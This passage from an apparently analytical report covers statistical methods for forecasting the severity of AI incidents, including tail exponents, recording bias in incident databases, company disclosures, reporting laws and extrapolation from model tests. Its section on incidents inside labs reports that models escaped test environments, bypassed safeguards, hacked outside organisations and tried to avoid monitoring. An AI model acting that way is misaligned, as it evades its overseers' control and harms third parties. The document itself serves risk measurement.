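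Exposure adjustment corrects only the rate of incidents, because dividing every count by the same number of miles doesn't change the slope of the severity plot. In the earlier example, where α falls to 1.6, the estimated chance of a catastrophe per incident would still be 80 times too low even with a perfect measure of exposure. Greater exposure may also increase severity, because a fault in a system with more users can harm more people at once. Matias and Zhang note that Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September 2026, quickly reached over four million users.

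### Stable exponents and how to detect a change

An exponent can stay the same while the causes of incidents change. The tail exponent for data breaches held steady as losses grew, and the share of terrorist attacks that were severe held steady as attacks became more frequent. This makes sense if something other than the immediate cause determines severity. If the size of a breach depends mainly on how many records an organisation holds, it may not matter whether a criminal or an AI agent steals them. The exponent for AI incidents might also hold steady if their severity depends mainly on how many people use each system.

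Other exponents have changed, however, including those for Brazilian cities, so stability is something to test. The test requires many severe incidents. Suppose a forecaster compares two periods with n incidents above the threshold in each. The standard error of each estimate is (α − 1)/√n, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from α₁ to α₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the forecaster needs

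n ≈ 7.84 · [(α₁ − 1)² + (α₂ − 1)²] / (α₁ − α₂)².

Detecting a fall in the exponent from 2.0 to 1.7 requires about 130 incidents in each period, or 260 in total. Detecting a fall from 2.4 to 2.1 requires about 280 in each period. With only 64 incidents in each period, a forecaster would miss the fall from 2.0 to 1.7 about half the time, yet that fall makes an incident 16 times as likely to reach 10,000 times the threshold. If incidents come in groups of five from the same fault, five times as many are needed.

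The AI Incident Database has perhaps 150 fatal incidents so far. It gained 365 entries in the nine months to July 2026, counting the 108 that Atherton reports for November to January. If 8% of new entries involve deaths, as in the CSET sample, collecting another 130 fatal incidents would take about 40 months. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, they could complete tasks about 1,000 times as long by the time the test had enough data. The dispute over whether wars became less deadly after 1945 involves the same problem, but the technology behind AI incidents changes much faster than warfare does.

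Until enough data exist, failing to find a change in the exponent is weak evidence that it is stable. A forecaster who assumes a constant exponent needs a reason to think that the same factor, such as the number of records an organisation holds, still limits severity.

### Giving recent incidents more weight

A forecaster who suspects a change can give recent incidents more weight. With a half-life of one year, for example, an incident counts half as much as one that happened a year later. The estimate then follows a changing exponent more closely, but it relies on fewer incidents.

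Suppose a ten-year record contains 100 incidents, spread evenly, and α has fallen steadily from 3 to 2. An unweighted fit gives an α of about 2.44, so its forecast of the current probability that an incident is at least 10,000 times the threshold is too low by a factor of about 60. If an incident's weight halves with each year of age, the estimate is about 2.13 and the forecast is too low by a factor of only 3.3. But the weighted record contains only as much information as 29 equally weighted incidents, so the ratio between the top and bottom of the forecast's 95% range grows from about 200 to about 2,000.

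Weighting is worthwhile in this example because α has drifted so far that the unweighted forecast would almost certainly be far too low. If α had stayed at 2, weighting would only have added noise. To choose a half-life, the forecaster therefore has to judge how fast α is changing, and 100 incidents provide little evidence of that. Information from outside the severity record can help. For example, a company that has just allowed its agents to make payments has good reason to give less weight to its older incidents.

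Giving recent incidents more weight helps only once the new kinds of incident are in the record. A forecast made in June 2026 would have had nothing like the break-in at Hugging Face in its data, however heavily it weighted the latest month.

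## When incidents are recorded unevenly

A fit can use only the incidents that reached a database, and most AI incidents probably never do. These omissions shift the fitted exponent unless databases miss large and small incidents equally often. A large incident may be much more likely to make the news than a small one, or much less likely if its harm is spread thinly over many people.

### From harm to database entry

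Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause and keep a record of it. The record has to reach someone who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 80% of the incidents that reached it, about a quarter of all incidents would end up in the database, and if each let through half, fewer than 2% would.

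Even the company that runs an AI system can fail to detect an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases of its models hacking into outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The breaches had taken place between April and July, but Anthropic announced them days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents.

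Recognising AI as the cause is often harder. Someone may never learn that a model rejected their loan application. Attackers do not announce that they used AI, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that failed attacks go unreported.

Companies seldom report incidents themselves. The AI Incident Database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyzed 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users report too little.

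The databases therefore depend on journalists, who cover some incidents far more than others. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied had between 1 and 58 reports. If every report had a 5% chance of prompting someone to submit the incident, an incident with one report would have a 5% chance of entering the database, and one with 58 reports would have a 95% chance.

Even when an incident passes every filter, its record may not preserve its size and date. The OECD's monitor puts the three Anthropic breaches in a single entry dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests. Entry 1633 in the AI Incident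 Database, which includes the institute's own report, appears to cover all 19.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic incidents that clearly involve AI and have vocal, English-speaking victims, such as a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias that surfaces through lawsuits has a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harm to poor or remote communities has a low chance. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country may penalise residents of certain postcodes, and the lender may replace it before anyone notices the pattern.

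### How uneven recording changes the exponent

Let r(x) be the recording probability for an incident of size x. The density of the recorded sizes is then proportional to the true density multiplied by r(x):

recorded density ∝ x^(−α) · r(x).

If r(x) is 10% at every size, it cancels out when the shares are scaled to add up to one, so the estimate of α is unbiased. Its margin of error is wider, though, because the record contains fewer incidents. The recorded rate of incidents is a tenth of the true rate, which makes the forecast number of catastrophes too low by the same factor.

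Now suppose that the recording probability grows as size to the power b. Then

recorded density ∝ x^(−α) · x^b = x^(−(α − b)).

The fit gives α − b instead of α, so the tail looks heavier than it is. The share of incidents at least M times the threshold appears to be M^(−(α − b − 1)) but is really M^(−(α − 1)), so the record overstates it by a factor of M^b.

With b = 0.4, a database is 2.5 times as likely to record an incident that is ten times as large. If the true α is 2.3, the fit gives 1.9. The true share of incidents at least 10,000 times the threshold is about one in 160,000, but the fit implies one in 4,000, 40 times too many. Historical records are missing small catastrophes, which could create the same kind of bias.

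Small biases at several filters can add up to a b of this size. An incident's chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each filter, so the exponents add. If the chance of detection grows as x^0.1, the chance of a news report as x^0.2 and the chance that a database picks up the report as x^0.1, then b is 0.4.

If incident severity follows a power law and the chance of recording an incident is also a power law in severity, the recorded incidents follow a power law too, because the product of two power laws is a power law. They form a straight line on a log-log plot and can pass every test of fit, so the bias would not be visible in the record.

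The forecast number of very large incidents is less wrong than their estimated share of all incidents, because the database also understates the overall rate. If incidents are certain to be recorded only once they reach 10,000 times the threshold, an incident at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of being recorded, and the database contains about 3.6% of all incidents above the threshold. The estimated share of very large incidents is then 40 times too high, but the estimated rate is 28 times too low, so the forecast number is only 1.4 times too high. If recording is already certain at 100 times the threshold, the errors offset each other less. The database then contains 23% of incidents, the fitted exponent is about 1.92, and the forecast number is seven times too high.

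Correcting only one of the errors can make the forecast worse. A forecaster who learns that the database misses 96% of incidents might multiply the rate by 28 and leave the exponent unchanged. In the first example, the forecast would then go from 1.4 times too high to 40 times too high.

### Large harms that go unrecorded

The bias reverses if databases miss large harms more often than small ones. This can happen when publicity depends on the harm to each victim rather than on the total. A pricing algorithm that overcharges ten million people by $5 each does $50 million of damage, but each customer has little reason to complain. A voice-cloning scam that takes $20,000 from one pensioner may make the local news.

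If the recording probability falls as x^(−0.4), b is −0.4 and a true α of 2.3 appears as 2.7. The estimated share of incidents at least 10,000 times the threshold is then 40 times too small. Even if the database records every incident at the threshold, it misses about a quarter of all incidents above it. This time the two errors compound, so the forecast number of very large incidents is 52 times too low.

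All three cases in the table produce a fitted exponent of 1.9, so a forecaster who sees only the record cannot tell which bias is present.

| Recording probability | True α | Incidents at least 10,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as x^(−0.4) | 1.5 | 1 in 100 |
| Same at every size | 1.9 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Grows as x^0.4 | 2.3 | 1 in 160,000 |

Public databases probably have a mix of these biases. Mengesha and colleagues say they over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. Among car crashes or scams, larger incidents are probably easier to find. For harms too private or too thinly spread for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

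### Incidents inside AI laboratories

Sources told Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. The models escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Some of this happened in internal tests and some in the real world, and many of the cases were not yet public. By comparison, the AI Incident Database had fewer than 2,000 entries in November 2026.

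A severity fit would exclude most of these incidents because they are not known to have caused real-world harm. The incidents include failed attempts and tests in which researchers deliberately provoked misbehaviour. In one such test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but it could not complete the task any other way.

They do suggest that disclosure depends on severity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident the company had seen, and the public learned of it about two months before Mills reported on the tens of thousands of others. A positive b would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the investigations were still under way and could turn up something worse.

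The investigations also changed the probability that an incident is recorded. Part of the recent growth in reports of agents breaking out of tests comes from companies searching their old test logs, so a forecaster who treated all of that growth as a rise in the incident rate would overestimate the trend.

### What companies tell investors

Company filings could in principle provide a record of incidents that does not depend on news coverage. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and losses, and misleading statements can expose them to lawsuits. To test how often AI incidents appear in these filings, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident.

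Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings as specific events. For another three, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly identifying the incident. In 278 cases the filings discussed only the general type of technology or harm, and in 22 they contained nothing related. As a check, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

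The incidents that did appear mostly had financial or legal consequences for the company. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge related to its Cruise robotaxis. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 generative AI errors.

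The effect of severity on disclosure is unclear. Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents, one of 50 moderate ones and four of 215 limited ones, counting the three legal cases. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the study had only a 23% probability of detecting a threefold difference in disclosure rates between severe and limited incidents. If severe incidents were typically 100 times as harmful as limited ones, a threefold difference would put b at about 0.24. That would overstate the share of incidents at 10,000 times the threshold by a factor of nine, so the study does not rule out a substantial bias.

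In its larger comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* also found that companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. It checked whether company filings mentioned the relevant type of risk before or after each of 1,901 incidents. They did for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

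Securities filings record losses to companies more reliably than harm to others. To be reported, an incident also has to matter relative to the company's size, so a loss that would dominate a small company's report may not appear in Alphabet's. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* involved no company registered with the US securities regulator.

The 1.3% figure shows how little of the existing record a forecaster could rebuild without the news. It is not an estimate of the share of AI incidents that become public, because all 307 incidents were already in a database built mainly from news reports, and Chincholikar and Chawla did not search the filings for others.

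### Reporting laws and breaks in the record

Governments have begun to require companies to report AI incidents, but mostly just serious ones. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reporting requirements in these two laws are limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

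A law that requires companies to report only severe incidents can change the fitted exponent even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Suppose the true α is 2.3 and a database has recorded 20% of incidents at every size, so a fit gives the correct α. A new law then makes companies publish every incident at least ten times as large as the smallest size included in the fit. The database now records five times as many of these large incidents, although the total number it records rises by only a fifth. A fit to all the incidents recorded under the new law gives an α of about 1.87, which overstates the share of incidents at least 10,000 times that smallest size by a factor of 54.

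A forecaster who knows the date and the legal threshold can avoid this error by fitting only incidents above the threshold. In the example, the database recorded a constant 20% of these before the law and all of them afterwards, so α is unbiased in both periods. The forecaster still has to estimate the rate separately for each period, because combining them without a correction would make large incidents appear to have become five times as frequent.

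In practice, it may be hard to tell which incidents the law requires companies to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed although the AI Act may not have required it. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that another OpenAI incident, involving a wiki, fell below the Act's threshold for serious incidents. If companies start reporting borderline cases voluntarily, the probability that an incident is recorded will change even if the law doesn't.

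Most of these reports may also never reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies in the EU report to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish the reports. They add that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either. Regulators could end up with a fairly complete but confidential record of a few severe incidents, while the public has an uneven record of many smaller ones.

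The laws also leave out many AI systems. In response to the New York rules, Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. By early 2026, people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A record that covered only the leading developers would miss most failures of these systems, however severe.

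### Fitting only above a complete size

Seismologists have a similar problem because their instruments miss small earthquakes. They estimate the magnitude above which a network detects every earthquake in a region, then fit a straight line only to the earthquakes above that limit. The limit often appears as a bend in the plot, with fewer small earthquakes than the line predicts. The limit falls as networks improve, so seismologists use a different one for each period.

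This works because an earthquake's chance of detection rises steeply with magnitude and soon reaches 100%. For AI incidents, that chance may rise so slowly that few incidents lie above the limit. In the earlier example where recording becomes certain at 100 times the threshold, a record of 1,000 incidents would contain only 11 that large. A rough estimate of α needs 50, which would require a record of about 4,500 incidents. The automatic method of choosing a threshold would not solve this, because the biased part of the record is almost perfectly straight and contains nearly all the data.

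For diffuse harms, there may be no size above which the records are complete. If databases are less likely to record a harm when it is spread over more people, raising the threshold leaves only the worst-recorded incidents.

The method is more promising for a narrow class of incidents. A list of deaths in US robotaxi crashes is probably close to complete, since police, regulators and reporters all have reason to investigate each one. A forecaster could also set a lower severity cutoff for countries where database compilers search local news thoroughly than for countries where they rely on English-language reports. But each of these fits would use few incidents, and forecasters can learn little about cyberattacks from the tail of robotaxi deaths.

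### Comparing overlapping databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. This method is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss. Two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose database A contains n_A incidents, database B contains n_B, and m incidents are in both. A has therefore captured a share m/n_B of B's incidents. If the databases work independently and every incident has the same chance of being found, A should have captured the same share of all N incidents. So n_A/N = m/n_B, which gives

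N = n_A · n_B / m.

Databases that rely on the same news are not independent. Suppose 5,000 incidents happen and 1,000 of them make the news. Database A contains 400 of the reported incidents (40%) and database B contains 300 (30%). If being in one database doesn't affect a reported incident's chance of being in the other, 120 incidents are in both. The formula then gives 400 × 300/120 = 1,000, which is the number of incidents that made the news and leaves out the other 4,000.

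The two largest public records, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, resemble the example. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. An estimate based on their overlap would mostly measure how well each one covers the news.

Missed matches between databases make the estimate too high. When *Whose Risks Count?* merged three databases, it kept records separate if it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a wrong merge would erase one. This is sensible for building a collection, but it can miss true matches. Missing 20 of the 120 matches in the example would raise the estimated total from 1,000 to 1,200. Since shared sources have the opposite effect, a forecaster may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

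The overlap can also show how recording depends on size. If database A contains 20% of B's incidents that cost about $10,000 and 50% of those that cost about $100,000, then A's recording probability grows as cost to the power b = 0.4. If both databases draw on the news, however, this figure reflects only the editors' preference for large incidents among those already reported. Journalists also favor large incidents, so the true b is higher.

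A better second source would be independent of the news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared database that would combine public incidents with insurers' private records. Insurers learn of a loss when a customer files a claim, even if no journalist hears of it. But most AI risks currently fall under cyber or liability policies that do not mention AI, so insurers might not label these claims as AI incidents. Insurers' records would also miss losses too small to claim and harm to people without insurance.

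The same proposal includes a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity might encourage companies to report more incidents, but it would also make capture–recapture harder, since researchers need enough detail to recognise the same incident in two databases.

### Modelling the recording probability

A forecaster who knows how the recording probability depends on incident size can correct for it. If the probability grows as x^b, where x is the size, the true exponent is the fitted exponent plus b. For any other pattern, the forecaster can weight each recorded incident by one divided by its recording probability. An incident with a 5% chance of being recorded then counts as 20, on the assumption that 19 similar ones are missing. The weighting corrects the rate as well as the exponent, but it cannot account for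 kinds of incidents that no one records.

A forecaster cannot estimate b from the recorded incidents alone, because fitting them gives only α − b. The forecaster has to compare the database with a more complete list. One such list exists for robotaxi collisions, because California requires companies to report them. If the AI Incident Database contained 2% of the collisions with $10,000 of damage and 5% of those with $100,000, b would be 0.4. There is no reason to expect the same value for fraud or for harm from chatbots.

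Small errors in b matter because a forecast extends so far. If b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the estimated share of incidents at least 10,000 times the threshold would vary by a factor of six, and a range of 0 to 0.8 would raise that factor to 1,600. Collecting more incidents in the same way reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty in b.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels, as long as the bias stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues use this argument to compare harm between periods. It also applies to exponents. If the bias b is constant, a fall of 0.3 in the fitted exponent means the true exponent has also fallen by 0.3. But new reporting laws, searches of old test logs, and surges of media interest can all change b.

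Delays in recording create another difference between periods. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents from past years, so its counts for those years change. Sudden incidents probably enter the database sooner than diffuse harms, which may surface only when someone sues years later. A forecaster who weights the latest incidents most heavily to follow a changing tail therefore relies most on the least complete part of the record.

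## Estimating rare failures from tests, scenarios and expert judgment

When developers test an AI model before release, they have a record of every question and answer, so the results avoid the uneven recording that distorts incident databases. But a test may contain a few thousand questions, while users may ask billions, so estimating the rarest failures still requires extrapolation.

### From test questions to a model's worst answers

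A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never appeared in testing.

For each test question, they first estimate the probability p of a harmful answer. They then convert p into a score,

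ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 1. Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is roughly a one-in-1,000 score. Through these ten points they fit the line

ln S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of questions that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative.

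The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the upper tail of the scores is exponential (ξ = 0 in the generalized Pareto family). To forecast the worst of n questions, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

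ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this back into a probability gives −ln p_n ∝ n^(1/a), so the power law describes the logarithm of the probability rather than the harm.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^(−6)) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The worst of 10,000 questions should then have a chance of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

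To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, a set 10 to 900 times as large. They also forecast two related quantities and compared their method with a log-normal alternative, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from orders of magnitude into factors.

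| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one question | 50 times | 240 times |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 times | 330 times |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. But because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

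Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, to save computing power. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full answers to each question and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any question would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

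### When the test lacks a rare kind of question

The method did worse in an independent test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

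The forecast error has three parts. Random noise in the few highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. The forecast will be too low if the scores have a tail heavier than an exponential.

The third part arises when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. A fit to incident records has the same weakness when a rare kind of incident has a heavier tail than the others.

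Unlike incident analysts, developers can change the model to make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum did this by training small models. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model could lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

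### Measuring small probabilities

The forecast requires an accurate probability of a harmful answer to each question, and ordinary sampling takes many answers to estimate this when harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% got at least one.

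To avoid so much sampling, they alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x, and p(x) is the probability that the original does, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer in 500. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

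Small changes in a request's wording had large effects. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that to 19%. The paraphrases were not attempts to defeat the safeguards. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst result among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both. They used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so the method assigns zero probability to any result worse than the worst one already measured. Their study provides better inputs for a forecast but does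 not test a long extrapolation.

### Known sampling, unknown harm

Anyone fitting an exponent to incidents has to allow for events that nobody recorded and for systems that changed over the period covered. In a test, the evaluators choose the questions, record every result and keep the model fixed. They can also hold back most of the questions and use them to check many forecasts at once. Schwarzer and Niekum did this and found that the method failed on toxic prompts. A forecaster of AI catastrophes would have to wait years for a comparable check.

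However, the result applies only to questions from the same source as the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of extremely long or repetitive replies in stages. If one prompt in ten passes the first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes the next, about one in 100 passes both. After each stage, the method generates new prompts near those that passed, so it can reach rare behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from random numbers converted into words, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

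Real conversations are a more relevant source of data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) takes past conversations without identifying details, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The developer can state the expected failure rate before release and compare it with the rate users encounter afterward. But direct counting is imprecise for rare failures. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 30,000 failures.

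Past conversations also leave out anything users start doing after release. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and they note that attackers adapt their questions to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of questions can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases when the number of questions is large enough. Agents are even harder to simulate, because evaluators may have to recreate the outside systems the model acted on.

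Even if tests perfectly predicted how often a model gives dangerous answers, they would not estimate how often those answers lead to serious incidents, or how severe the incidents would be. Suppose users ask a billion questions a day and one in a million gets a dangerous answer, for a total of 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If one in 100,000 of these led to a serious incident, there would be one about every 100 days, compared with one about every 27 years if only one in ten million did.

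### Loss distributions borrowed from similar hazards

To estimate harm without AI data, a forecaster can start from the distribution of losses in a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a "lookalike distribution". The forecaster divides a process into stages, gives each stage a distribution of costs or delays, and specifies how trouble at one stage affects the next. A computer then simulates the process many times, with and without AI.

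For a stage that AI takes over, Perrier suggests keeping the distribution for ordinary automation but adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

F(t) = (1 − ε) · F_ordinary(t) + ε · F_extreme(t),

where each F(t) is the chance that the cost or delay is at most t. The extreme part can be a power law. Experts choose ε and the tail exponent at first, and the forecaster updates them as data arrive.

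Perrier's example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Both changes follow from the assumption that AI would usually do better but occasionally fail badly. The total appears to add forecasting errors, in per cent, to picking and delivery times, so its size has no clear meaning. In a second simulation, which modelled each stage as working or failing, AI raised the average as well as the tail.

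The choice of which hazard to compare AI with can affect a forecast more than anything else. For AI failures in energy systems, one forecaster might borrow the tail exponent of nuclear accidents, about 0.55, and another that of US blackouts, about 1.3. The first would expect about one failure in 160 to be at least 10,000 times the threshold, while the second would expect about one in 160,000.

Data can correct the assumptions about ordinary failures fairly soon, but correcting those about the tail takes much longer. If 2% of runs produce an extreme failure (ε = 2%), about 150 runs of the real process give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A rough estimate of the exponent for extreme failures needs 50 of them, which would take about 2,500 runs. Until then, a good fit to the bulk of the data is almost no evidence for the assumed tail. The method is still useful for comparing assumptions,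 and it can cover a system that has not yet caused any incident.

### Expert ratings of severity levels

Experts can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among MIT FutureTech's five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by September 2030. They answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers and reasons.

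Assuming organisations and governments add no further AI safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

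These figures cover harm from a whole category of risk over five years, not the severity of single incidents, so many small frauds could add up to a catastrophic loss. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot study, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The experts also had to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, including harm to privacy or democracy.

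The confidence intervals, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, reflect differences among the experts, not their accuracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. They note that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled general forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

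Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people. The higher death toll could explain the gap. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, an event 800 times as deadly is 800 times rarer, which would reduce 21% to about 0.03%.

The survey can be scored in 2030, at least roughly. The experts' probabilities add up to the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level, even if the risks are related. Without new safeguards, that number is at least 2.5. If none of the 24 risks reached that level, the result would count against the experts, but how strongly depends on how much the risks overlap. Under the experts' probabilities, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 7% if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 78% if they all depended on the same events. New safeguards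 would further complicate the scoring, because the experts may have imagined different ones. Asking the same experts to forecast smaller, countable harms over the next year would test their calibration sooner.

### Comparison with an exponent fitted to incidents

The methods estimate different quantities, so close agreement between them would not be strong confirmation of any one result.

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | Possible check |
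|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent fitted to incidents | How much rarer larger incidents are | Recording and the severity tail stay the same | Later incidents |
| Extrapolation from tests | Chance of a very bad answer | Users' questions resemble the test questions | Held-back questions, then logs after release |
| Lookalike distributions | Losses from a particular use of AI | AI failures resemble those of another hazard | Losses as they accumulate |
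| Expert survey | Chance of each level of harm from a kind of risk | Experts' beliefs match real frequencies | Outcomes in 2030, or smaller harms sooner |

A forecaster can use tests to estimate the rate of bad answers, records of AI incidents or a similar hazard to estimate the harm that follows, and expert judgment for steps without data. The errors in these estimates multiply when they are combined. If the rate of bad answers is uncertain by a factor of 50 and the share of incidents that become catastrophes by a factor of 1,000, the forecast could be off by a factor of 50,000. More testing would reduce only the factor of 50.
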